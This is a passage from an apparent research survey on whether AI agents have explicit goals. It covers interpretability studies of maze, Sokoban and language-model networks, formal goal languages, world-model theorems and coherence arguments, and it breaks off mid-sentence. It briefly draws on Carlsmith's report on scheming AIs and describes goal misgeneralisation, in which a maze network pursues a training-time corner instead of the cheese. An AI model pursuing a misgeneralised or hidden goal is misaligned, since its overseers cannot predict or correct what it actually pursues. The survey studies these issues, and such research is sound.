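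Bellot and colleagues derive exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after a known change like this one. Ruling out a decision is generally easier if the new condition was common in training. If the system learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. The observer can also rule out fewer decisions if the system pursues something that merely correlates with recovery. Even in familiar situations, an observer cannot establish all of the system's beliefs from its behaviour, including whether it considers its own decisions fair, in the sense that a patient from another group would have done equally well.

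The theorems assume that the system maximises its expected utility and, in their basic form, that it predicts the effects of its decisions correctly in training. Under those assumptions, they also show that watching a system in several different environments narrows the range of world models it could have. That supports Kenton and colleagues' approach of changing the environment on purpose. Such changes can test one goal against another, as long as the two goals would lead to different moves in at least one trial. If the mouse that always walked left still does so when the cheese is on the right, that single trial is strong evidence that the cheese is not its goal, provided that the mouse could smell where it was.

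## Looking for goals inside trained networks

Researchers can read every number an artificial network computes and overwrite any of them while it runs, which they can't do with a mouse's brain. They can therefore investigate, without relying on behaviour alone, whether training produces a separate goal component in a network designed without one.

### The goal slot

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes a picture that he finds behind much discussion of AI alignment. It divides a system's thinking into a "goal slot", which holds the system's goal, and a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes its world model and its ability to work out how to achieve goals. If someone changes the goal in the slot, the same engine pursues the new goal just as skilfully. The instructed mouse's signal is a goal slot built by its trainers. The reward-trained mouse's trainers didn't build one, but the mouse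 might have formed one internally.

Carlsmith calls a system that divides in this way *cleanly* goal-directed. In a *messy* one, the apparent goal comes from a tangle of heuristics and impulses, each triggered by particular circumstances. People seem to be a mixture of the two. They can reason through an unfamiliar task, but they also grab a cookie without deciding to when they pass the jar. Carlsmith expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning, and the need for speed in a narrow range of environments to favour heuristics. For example, a bond trader with good instincts may outperform one who reasons through every trade, but the same instincts would mislead them when trading cryptocurrency.

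Messy systems are harder to redirect because their values and skills are mixed together. Carlsmith imagines an animal rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. He will probably do the job worse than an equally able colleague who enjoys it, because the compassion that led him to take the job also distracts him from it.

Evidence for a goal slot therefore requires that researchers can read the goal from the network's internal state, and that changing that state makes the network competently pursue a different goal. The new behaviour should also extend over many steps, because a simple reflex can change direction without a goal slot.

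### Reading and writing activations

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small model, often a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers. For example, they could record a mouse network's activations over thousands of trials, label each recording with the side the cheese was on, and train a probe to predict the side. If the probe is right on new trials, the activations contain information about where the cheese is.

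A network may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, although the task requires no planning. A probe may also succeed just because the answer is obvious from the input, so careful studies compare it with a baseline probe that reads the input directly. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers *intervene* by overwriting the activations with different information and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

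Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be found inside trained networks, because different systems may implement the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But one can usually reorder a network's neurons without changing what it computes, which makes it hard to find what many networks share by comparing their raw weights. The result is weaker evidence about what can be found in the activations of a single network.

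They also argue that a goal can lie partly outside the system. A mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow. A probe might then detect "yellow" but not "cheese", though "yellow" is more useful for predicting what the mouse will do with a lemon.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right region. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right, a case of goal misgeneralisation.

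The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. They could predict whether the network would reach the cheese from three distances in the maze, with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the walking distance. Cheese that is visibly close seems to trigger the network's pursuit of it.

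About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, which are grids of activations whose positions correspond to positions in the maze. In 11 of them, the activations were high where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

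They then raised a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, at a chosen position. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This control was partial and weakened farther from the usual route to the top right. With no cheese in the maze, the typical probability of each correct step towards the chosen square averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.695 per step, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

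The edit resembles moving the cheese more than changing what the mouse seeks, although Mini and colleagues call what they found goal representations. It changes where the network represents the cheese, and the network then responds to that location as it normally would. Their other experiments fit this reading. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese, and subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

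Another edit, adding a "top-right vector", drew the network towards the corner. Applying both edits at once produced both effects, which suggests that the network has separate mechanisms for cheese and the corner rather than one slot that can hold either.

### Plans for pushing boxes

A network can undo a wrong turn in a maze, but some mistakes in the puzzle game Sokoban are permanent. The player has to push boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on all three Sokoban studies below, told the interviewer Filan in *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming* that mazes therefore select less strongly for long-term planning. The Sokoban networks carry a memory from one move to the next and learned by reinforcement learning, without a built-in world model or planning procedure.

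Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. The probes did far better than baseline probes that took the board as input. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

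They then wrote plans into the network. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. They changed the activations on the short route to encode "never" and added an arrow at the start of the long one. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent solved the level by the long path in 98.8% of cases and pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. In these cases, the network carried out the altered plan over many moves. Random edits of similar size had the same effect in only 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

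Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on much harder levels and added probes for the next box the agent would move and the next target it would fill.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of the probe (F1 score, out of 100) | Edits that changed the behaviour as intended | Same, in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
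| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the best case for the box directions, an edit counts as successful if at least one of the alternative directions worked without getting the box stuck. Editing the next target, the closest thing in the table to a goal, had almost no effect. When the researchers stopped imposing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. The edits had overwritten the route but left intact whatever made the network look for a solution.

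*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the planning mechanism. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold planned moves. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Editing the channels for the agent's own moves succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits using the earlier probe, which also relied on channels that only correlated with the plan.

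The network's weights extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it, so another route can replace it. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and that it has a learned value function. The evidence for internal planning is very good, but the evidence for a value function is more debatable. In the 2024 study, researchers looked for a representation of each plan's value and did not find one. The 2025 study treats the strength of the activations along a route as the route's value, but this strength doesn't reflect the route's length, even though the network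 lost reward for every step in training. The network tends to take short routes because they connect to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

None of these experiments gave the network a different goal, such as keeping the boxes off the targets. The preference for targets seems to be built into the weights that start routes at them, so there may be no single place to edit the goal.

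### Many goals, but only reflexes

In a later blog post, *Searching for Goals*, Bush considers Sokoban unsuitable for testing whether a network can switch goals. The post instead examines a network with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a Minecraft-inspired game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The player must pursue many subgoals at different times, so a goal slot should be useful.

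Probes could predict which subgoal the agent would pursue, but baseline probes on the raw observation did equally well. The agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next task obvious. Using the probes to edit the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

Changing the weights worked better. Bush trained copies of the agent further with a reward for only one task, such as killing cows, while penalising changes to the weights. He then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original as good at the new task as the retrained copy.

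These few weights do not seem to be a general goal slot, because different goals seemed to involve their own sets of weights, and most of the goals were things the agent had already learned to do. Carlsmith suggests that redirecting a messy system might take more than a tiny adjustment, which would favour the goal-slot reading, but Bush thinks the transplant probably strengthened existing reflexes, such as gathering coal when there is coal nearby. The post concludes that the agent has reflexes that one can at least partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning that one can aim at a new goal. It adds that large language models might be different, because their training text may have taught them about almost any goal someone would want to give them.

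### A language model in a grid world

A language model agent already has a goal slot of sorts in its prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues investigate whether the model also forms an internal representation of the goal that controls its actions. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text drawing of a grid showing walls, a goal square and the model's position, and asked it for one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

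The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore seemed to respond to the goal's position rather than follow a fixed rule such as heading for the top right.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys work and stressed that the model had to pick one up before it could open a door.

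The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. A probe used these activations and the coordinates of a square to predict what the square contained. Repeating this for every square produced what the researchers call a cognitive map. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe consisting of a small neural network identified 75.7% of the squares correctly, while a linear probe identified only 39.1%. The maps nearly always marked the true goal square as a goal, but they also marked several of its neighbours. The probe's single best guess for the goal's location was on average less than two steps from the real goal, even in the largest grids.

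A blurred map could explain some of the model's mistakes. Suppose the goal is straight ahead, but the decoded map places it one square to the right. Moving right is then a mistake in the real grid but sensible on the map. The researchers calculated how often this happened.

| Grid size | Moves optimal in the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Real mistakes that were optimal on the map |
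|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the actions that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This would help separate ability from effort, which behavioural measures struggle to do.

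The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid, so even a wrong map would match many mistakes by chance. Conversely, 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real grid, depending on grid size. The real grid also predicts the model's moves slightly better overall than the map does. Some of the map's inaccuracy must therefore come from the probe, and the experiment can't measure how much comes from the model.

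The researchers also tried to decode the model's next ten moves together. Their best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. Using the activations from before reasoning, the decoder got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would give 0.1%, but moves along a path often repeat, so guessing one direction and repeating it would also beat 0.1%. Reasoning made the map less accurate, from about 75% to 60%. Reasoning seems to shift what the activations encode from the layout of the grid towards the next move.

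To test whether the model uses the information it contains, the researchers took pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. While the model processed one grid, they replaced some of its activations with those from the other. They tested three layers separately, and at each layer they tried replacing activations at the squares that differed, across the whole grid, and at the points just before and just after reasoning. The model's move did not change in any of the 456 attempts.

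Replacing the activations in all layers at once changed the move, but this is weak evidence for a goal representation. If every layer's activations for the grid come from the second grid, the model has in effect been given the second grid. If every layer's activations just before the answer come from the second run, the edit may simply copy that run's answer. The single-layer edits failed, but that doesn't rule out a goal representation, because the information could be spread over many layers. Arghal and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary and leave open whether a separate representation of the goal causes the model's moves. The experiments do show that the activations contain the goal's approximate location, which is unsurprising because that location was in the model's input.

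### Words chosen in advance

In language models, there is better causal evidence for a much smaller kind of goal, the word that a model is about to write. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which studies where such plans are located in a model's computation, likewise requires evidence both that the information is there and that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word and to write something beforehand that fits it.

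Researchers gave models from the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent the word "accountant" internally. Of the five models they examined internally, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Switching off the activation patterns that represent "accountant" made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making these patterns five times stronger greatly increased the probability of "an". This worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

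That is planning one word ahead. When the models completed rhyming couplets, the larger ones found a rhyme more than half the time and often identified it in advance, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues had reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku did shape its lines this way. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". When the researchers edited the internal representation of "rabbit", the model ended the line with a different word and changed the earlier words to fit. Within a single line of verse, the representation behaved much as a goal slot should.

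## Whether explicit goals make an agent more general

Training gives some networks parts of a goal slot, but nobody can count on it, so designers who want an agent to accept new goals usually build the slot themselves. According to the generality claim, an agent with explicit, formal goals will then handle more kinds of task, including ones it never trained on. The claim rests on three premises:

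- *Coverage:* people can write many different tasks in one goal language.
- *Transfer:* an agent that trains on some of the language's goals also succeeds at goals it has never seen.
- *Credit:* this success comes from the explicit, formal goals, and not just from varied training or sheer scale.

The hardest premise to test is that the explicit goals themselves make the agent more general. Researchers who design a goal language generally also use it to produce thousands of training tasks, and the variety of those tasks might explain everything the agent can do.

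### A world with trillions of goals

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, tested coverage and transfer on a grand scale. Working at DeepMind, they built XLand, a simulated 3D world in which up to three players move around, carry coloured objects and compete or cooperate. Every goal is a Boolean formula made from simple relations such as being near, on, seeing or holding something, for example:

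$$(\text{hold purple sphere} \wedge \text{near yellow sphere}) \vee \text{see opponent}$$

A player gets a reward of 1 at every step when its formula is true and 0 otherwise. A small vocabulary of relations can express many goals. The 12 objects in a test world form 66 pairs that could be near each other. That gives 45,760 goals that require three pairs to be near each other at once, and about 16 trillion goals that let the player choose among three such combinations. Hide and seek needs only one relation per player, because the seeker's goal is to see the opponent and the hider's goal is not to be seen.

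Even these formulas can't express every goal. Each describes only the present moment, so it can't require a mouse to touch a lever and then go to the cheese.

The agent receives a camera image and its own formula, but not its opponents' formulas. A part of the network called the *goal attention module* uses the formula to select relevant information from the agent's memory. It also exploits a fact about the word "or". An agent with the goal "A or B" can always ignore B and pursue A, so the best achievable value of the whole goal can't be lower than that of either part:

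$$V^*(A \vee B) \;\ge\; \max\{V^*(A),\, V^*(B)\}$$

The network therefore estimates a value for each option as well as for the whole formula. If an option's estimate is higher than the formula's, the agent concentrates on that option.

The final agent earned some reward on 95% of 11,746 test tasks held out of training. This required only one successful step out of 900, but the agent usually did much better. Stooke and colleagues compared its scores with a reference based on the best mixture of agents they had trained for each goal. The agent's median score was 112% of the reference, and 90% of its scores were at least 82% of it. The agent also averaged at least 65% of the best possible score on 42 hand-designed tasks, including Capture the Flag, which it had never played. These results are good evidence of transfer within XLand.

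The result is weaker evidence that explicit goals made the agent more general, because the researchers also relied on two training techniques. One selected tasks of suitable difficulty, on which the agent rarely scored high but reliably did better than random movement. The other, self reward-play, rewarded the agent for alternately making its formula true and false, which encouraged it to move things around. With both techniques, an agent scored on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. An agent trained without them learned nothing useful, although its goals were written in the same formal language.

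Stooke and colleagues also removed the goal attention module from some agents. They report a clear benefit from each component of their method and identify task selection as particularly important. But an agent without the module presumably still receives its formula, so this experiment compares two ways of processing a formula and doesn't test whether agents do better with a formula than with some other kind of goal.

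### Following unfamiliar instructions

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer with linear temporal logic, which can specify the order of events. One formula requires a robot to stay off green areas until it reaches blue or magenta, and then to stay off green until it reaches yellow. The agent had not trained on any of the test formulas, and its network never receives a whole formula. A program converts the formula into an automaton and extracts the next subgoal, which consists of something to reach and a set of things to avoid. When the agent completes that subgoal, the program supplies another.

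The researchers compared this design with four earlier ones, in a grid of letters and in a world of coloured zones where a robot steers using distance sensors.

| What guides the learned policy | Letters, easier formulas | Letters, harder | Robot, easier | Robot, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining formula | 62% | 24% | 57% | 12% |
| A code for the whole automaton | 90% | 82% | 94% | 70% |
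| A sequence of subgoals | 87% | 76% | 91% | 87% |
| Subgoals along a path that a heuristic chose | 87% | 65% | 88% | 70% |
| One subgoal at a time (Guo and colleagues) | 98% | 95% | 99% | 98% |

All five agents had formal goals in the same language, yet their success on the robot's harder formulas ranged from 12% to 98%. A formal goal is evidently not enough for transfer, and the way the policy receives the goal seems to matter a great deal. But the new method also changes the training by treating everything the agent must avoid as a strict constraint, and the effect of this change can't be separated in the table from the effect of handling subgoals one at a time.

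Another of their experiments tests this more directly. The researchers kept the strict safety training and changed how the policy receives its subgoal. In the plain version, the subgoal is a string of bits, with one bit for each basic term to reach and one for each combination of terms to avoid. Four colours need $4 + 2^4 = 20$ bits, and the 12 letters would need 4,108. In the other version, which did better, the policy receives only two sets of distances, one to whatever it should reach and one to whatever it should avoid. "Reach blue, avoid green" and "reach yellow, avoid magenta" then look alike to the policy, so anything it learns about one applies to the other.

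Here a change in representation improves performance, which supports giving the representation credit. But the change removes the formal vocabulary before the policy receives any input. It also alters the observations along with the goal, and it works only if the robot senses every colour in the same way. Guo and colleagues suspect that the difficulty in following temporal logic comes from the number of combinations of basic terms, not from the structure of the formulas.

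Because the agent handles one subgoal at a time, it can reach one in a way that makes the rest harder, as the coffee-fetching behaviour did when it chose the nearest coffee station. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may miss a solution that exists.

### Changing only the training goal

Hindsight relabelling credits an agent that misses its original goal with reaching a different one. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) comes closest to a clean test of how the choice of credited goals matters, because it keeps the network and the learning algorithm fixed and changes only those goals.

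Suppose an agent's goal is to stack block 1 on block 2, block 2 on block 3, and block 3 on block 4. It ends with block 2 on block 3, and a separate tower with block 7 on block 5 and block 5 on block 6. The researchers tried three ways of describing what the agent has achieved.

| Form of the relabelled goal | Goal in this example | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| The full final state | Every fact about every block | 51.0% |
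| Part of the original goal | Block 2 on block 3 | 82.4% |
| The same pattern with any objects | Block 7 on 5, and 5 on 6 | 78.6% |

The test set had 1,500 problems from ten planning domains, most of them much larger than the training problems. For example, agents trained with at most 14 blocks had to arrange 20 to 50. LAMA, a well-known classical planner, solved 80.8% of the same problems. The learned agents' figures are for the best of ten trained models in each domain, which the researchers selected using separate problems.

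The best form depends on the task. In a maze with a single target square, an agent that hasn't reached the target has achieved no part of the original goal, so the second method had nothing to relabel and found no successful path in 120 hours of training. The third method could replace the target with whatever square the agent had reached, and it learned to solve every test maze.

So the form of a goal can matter a lot, even when the rest of the method stays the same. But all three forms are explicit and formal, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer formal goals to informal ones. The form also affects what the agent learns from. An agent that gets credit for partial goals starts with small towers and moves on to bigger ones, so its tasks gradually get harder. An agent that gets credit only for full states has to reproduce many irrelevant details. It is also tested on an unfamiliar kind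 of goal, one that mentions only some of the facts.

None of the three forms helped when random exploration produced no useful examples. In a domain about planning hikes, no agent solved any problems. Relabelling also created a new problem in a domain about making sandwiches for children, some of whom can't eat gluten. An agent that wastes the gluten-free ingredients can never finish the task, but relabelling counts its attempt as a success because some of the children have eaten.

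### What a general agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about what must be true of any agent that is already general. In the paper, a goal is either a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must achieve now, at the next step or eventually, or a choice among several such sequences. The goal's *depth* $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

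The theorem concerns the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. By observing which actions a competent agent chooses for different goals, a tester can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ of this probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a lever delivers cheese 70% of the time, and a mouse has a failure rate of 0.1. The tester can use the mouse's choices to estimate the lever's probability to within 0.22 if the mouse is competent up to depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the estimate is within 0.065 at depth 1,001. The tester can do the same for every action in every state, so the agent's policy must contain a world model, meaning enough information to reconstruct how its whole environment works.

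The proof relies on goals that force a choice. The tester asks the mouse to press the lever ten times and either step left first and then get cheese at most $k$ times, or step right first and then get cheese more than $k$ times. The mouse can't control how often cheese appears, so all it can do is choose the better first step.

| $k$ | Chance of cheese at most $k$ times | Chance of more than $k$ times | Best first step |
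|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best first step changes between $k = 6$ and $k = 7$, which happens only if the lever delivers cheese between about 65% and 74% of the time. A tester who had never examined the lever could therefore learn that its success rate is in this range by watching the mouse's first steps. Goals with more presses would give a narrower range.

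The theorem does not apply to agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. An agent can also succeed on long formulas and still lack the competence that the theorem assumes. One like Guo and colleagues' can follow 98% of the robot's harder formulas, but it considers one subgoal at a time, so it would have no basis for choosing between stepping left and stepping right, which are equally easy.

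The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant and that it doesn't randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and requires competence at far fewer goals. An agent can't hide what it has learned by randomising, because it would fail too often. When $k = 8$, a mouse that tosses a coin succeeds half the time, although stepping left would give it an 85% chance. To have a failure rate of no more than 0.1, it must step left at least 88% of the time, and a tester who watches for long enough will notice that it favours left.

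It is unclear whether any real agent is this competent. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that some imperfect agents can't be. The proof covers agents that don't randomise and that choose each action from the current state and goal alone. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, some sufficiently deep goal exists on which the agent does worse. Small weaknesses can compound. If an agent crosses a bridge safely 90% of the time when 95% is possible, its chance of completing a goal that requires 100 crossings is less than half a percent of the best possible chance.

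Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They show that if an agent does well on goals that depend only on a particular transition, one can accurately estimate that transition's probability from the agent's choices, however badly it does elsewhere. For example, an agent that shops online may have an excellent model of the checkout page and a poor one of the login page. A practical drawback of their certification procedure is that the tester must already know the true probability to check the agent's implied estimate.

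Richens and colleagues' experiments suggest that uneven competence is less of a problem than the theorem implies. They trained agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to any of them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

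The theorem describes goals in temporal logic so that the tester can ask precise questions. Its conclusion, that generality requires a world model, holds for any agent that answers them well enough, whatever its architecture and however it was trained. The theorem therefore doesn't show that explicit formal goals make an agent more general. It also doesn't show what produces the world model, or that the agent uses it to plan.

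A goal language can help indirectly. If no agent can do well on sufficiently varied goals without learning how its environment works, then training on such goals pushes an agent to learn this, and it could use that knowledge for other goals too. Richens and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation of how training on some tasks leads to ability at others. A formal language makes it easy to produce varied goals and to check whether an agent has achieved them, and XLand used its formulas for both. On this account, the language contributes to generality mainly through the training tasks, and any other good source of varied, checkable tasks might work just as well.

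### The most general agents take goals in ordinary text

Language model agents are much more general than any agent that follows logical formulas, and their users tell them what to do in ordinary language. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 METR reported that the best model's time horizon, on mostly software tasks, was about an hour, and that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. They have grown much longer since. Time horizons measure length more than breadth, but a long software project involves many different subgoals that nobody wrote down in advance. The progress of these agents therefore suggests that generality does not depend on formal goals.

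A defender of the thesis can answer that a prompt is an explicit goal. This seems right, because users can replace the prompt without changing anything else. If so, language model agents are not evidence against explicit goals. Only formality is still in dispute, because no exact rule gives each expression in ordinary text its meaning.

A language model's prompt only describes the goal. During reinforcement learning, a program often measures progress towards that goal by running tests on the model's code or comparing its answer with a known solution. Sutton's complaint that predicting text gives a model no substantive goal doesn't apply to this later training. Formal goals may therefore have helped make these agents more general without appearing in any prompt.

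One way to test what formality adds at run time is to have a language model translate a request into the planning language PDDL and a classical planner find a plan. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested the translation step at the company Filuta AI, using goals that video game testers had written informally. All six language models translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The errors came from ambiguous wording and from things that the formal description of the game couldn't represent. Such errors can be hard to notice because a planner finds a plan for a mistranslated goal as efficiently as for the right one.

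The alternative is to let the language model do the planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) overturned the conclusion of influential earlier studies that language models couldn't reliably solve even simple planning problems. On 360 new problems modelled on a recent planning competition, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 did about as well as the planners.

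These results don't show which approach is better for a person with an informal request, because neither study tried both approaches on the same requests. In the planning study, the language models and the planners worked from the same formal problems, so the study compares ways of finding a plan, not ways of stating a goal. It does show that a user who already has a formal goal no longer needs a classical planner to get good results.

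Corrêa and colleagues also replaced the meaningful names in the problem descriptions with meaningless ones, so that a term such as "block" might become a random string. This leaves the formal content unchanged, and a classical planner does not use the original names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer problems after the change, though it remained competitive with the best planners. It must therefore have been getting some help from the everyday meanings of the words, which a formal language is designed to ignore.

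Formal goals were still useful for checking the answers. The researchers tested every plan with a validation program, which works only if the goal has an exact meaning.

### Agents that choose their own goals

Someone has to supply the goals in all these experiments, and nobody can list every skill that a general agent might need. Colas and colleagues argue that machines will acquire an open-ended range of skills only if they set their own goals, as children do. This is a further argument for explicit goals, because an agent needs a way to represent the goals it chooses from, and a way to tell whether it has achieved them so that it can learn from its attempts.

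Some agents represent no goals but still explore, because they get a reward whenever something surprises them. Colas and colleagues distinguish this kind of curiosity, which concerns prediction, from the kind that concerns control. The advantage of the second kind is that an agent that has practised reaching its own goals has a goal-conditioned policy, so a user can later ask for any skill it has mastered.

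It then needs a sensible way to choose. A mouse that simply picked the most rewarding goal would go to the nearest cheese for ever. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that agents should choose goals that will turn out better than they expect. For a goal $g$ and a starting state $s$, the attraction of the goal is

$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

where $V_g(s)$ is the value the agent would really obtain by pursuing the goal, and $\hat V_g(s)$ is its current estimate of that value. Suppose the mouse knows the way to the cheese, so that both numbers are 0.9. The attraction is zero. It is also zero for the top of a wall that the mouse can't climb and doesn't expect to. But if the mouse could reach a lever for a value of 0.8 and expects only 0.2, the lever's attraction is 0.6, so the mouse practises reaching the lever. As its estimate improves, the attraction disappears and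 the mouse moves on to something else.

Gershman's rule discourages an agent that chooses its own goals from declaring everything rewarding, because if the mouse expects a reward everywhere, nothing can exceed its expectations. He also relates the rule to human behaviour, describing an experiment in which adults asked young children to fetch a pencil from a wall. Most children took one within easy reach, but when the adults instead suggested making a game of it, children tended to jump for the high ones. They had set themselves a harder goal that could teach them something about how well they jump.

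The rule is hard to apply because it depends on a number the agent doesn't have. If the mouse knew that its estimate for the lever was too low by 0.6, it could correct the estimate without going anywhere. Instead, it has to predict where its predictions are wrong, perhaps from how quickly it has been improving at similar goals. Gershman has not tested the proposal in experiments and acknowledges it is not yet a fully worked-out algorithm.

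## Whether explicit goals make an agent more rational

An agent that can take on many goals, or invent its own, may still pursue each of them badly. According to the rationality claim, explicit formal goals would make its behaviour more consistently directed at them. In decision theory, "rational" usually means having coherent preferences, ones that don't contradict one another, while in everyday use it means choosing effective means to an end. A mouse that prefers cheese to water, water to bread and bread to cheese is incoherent, even if it is very good at getting whatever it wants at the moment. A mouse that always prefers cheese but wanders off before reaching it has coherent preferences and pursues them ineffectively.

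The argument for the claim needs three premises:

- *Utility:* a rational agent maximises a utility function, so designers should give it one.
- *Uptake:* a system that receives a stated goal, in training or in a prompt, will pursue that goal.
- *Persistence:* a stated goal keeps the system's behaviour consistent over a long task.

### Coherence and the twitching robot

The case for the utility premise usually starts with an example of exploitation. Suppose the mouse with circular preferences has some water. It will give up a crumb to swap the water for cheese, another to swap the cheese for bread, and a third to swap the bread for water. It ends up with the water it started with and three fewer crumbs. *Coherence arguments* generalise from such cases to the conclusion that any agent that doesn't maximise some expected utility is open to a sure loss. A superintelligent agent would presumably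 notice any such weakness that people could, so it should look to us like a utility maximiser.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, but argues that it tells us almost nothing about what the agent will do. Take any policy whatsoever and define a utility for each action $a$ after each history $h$:

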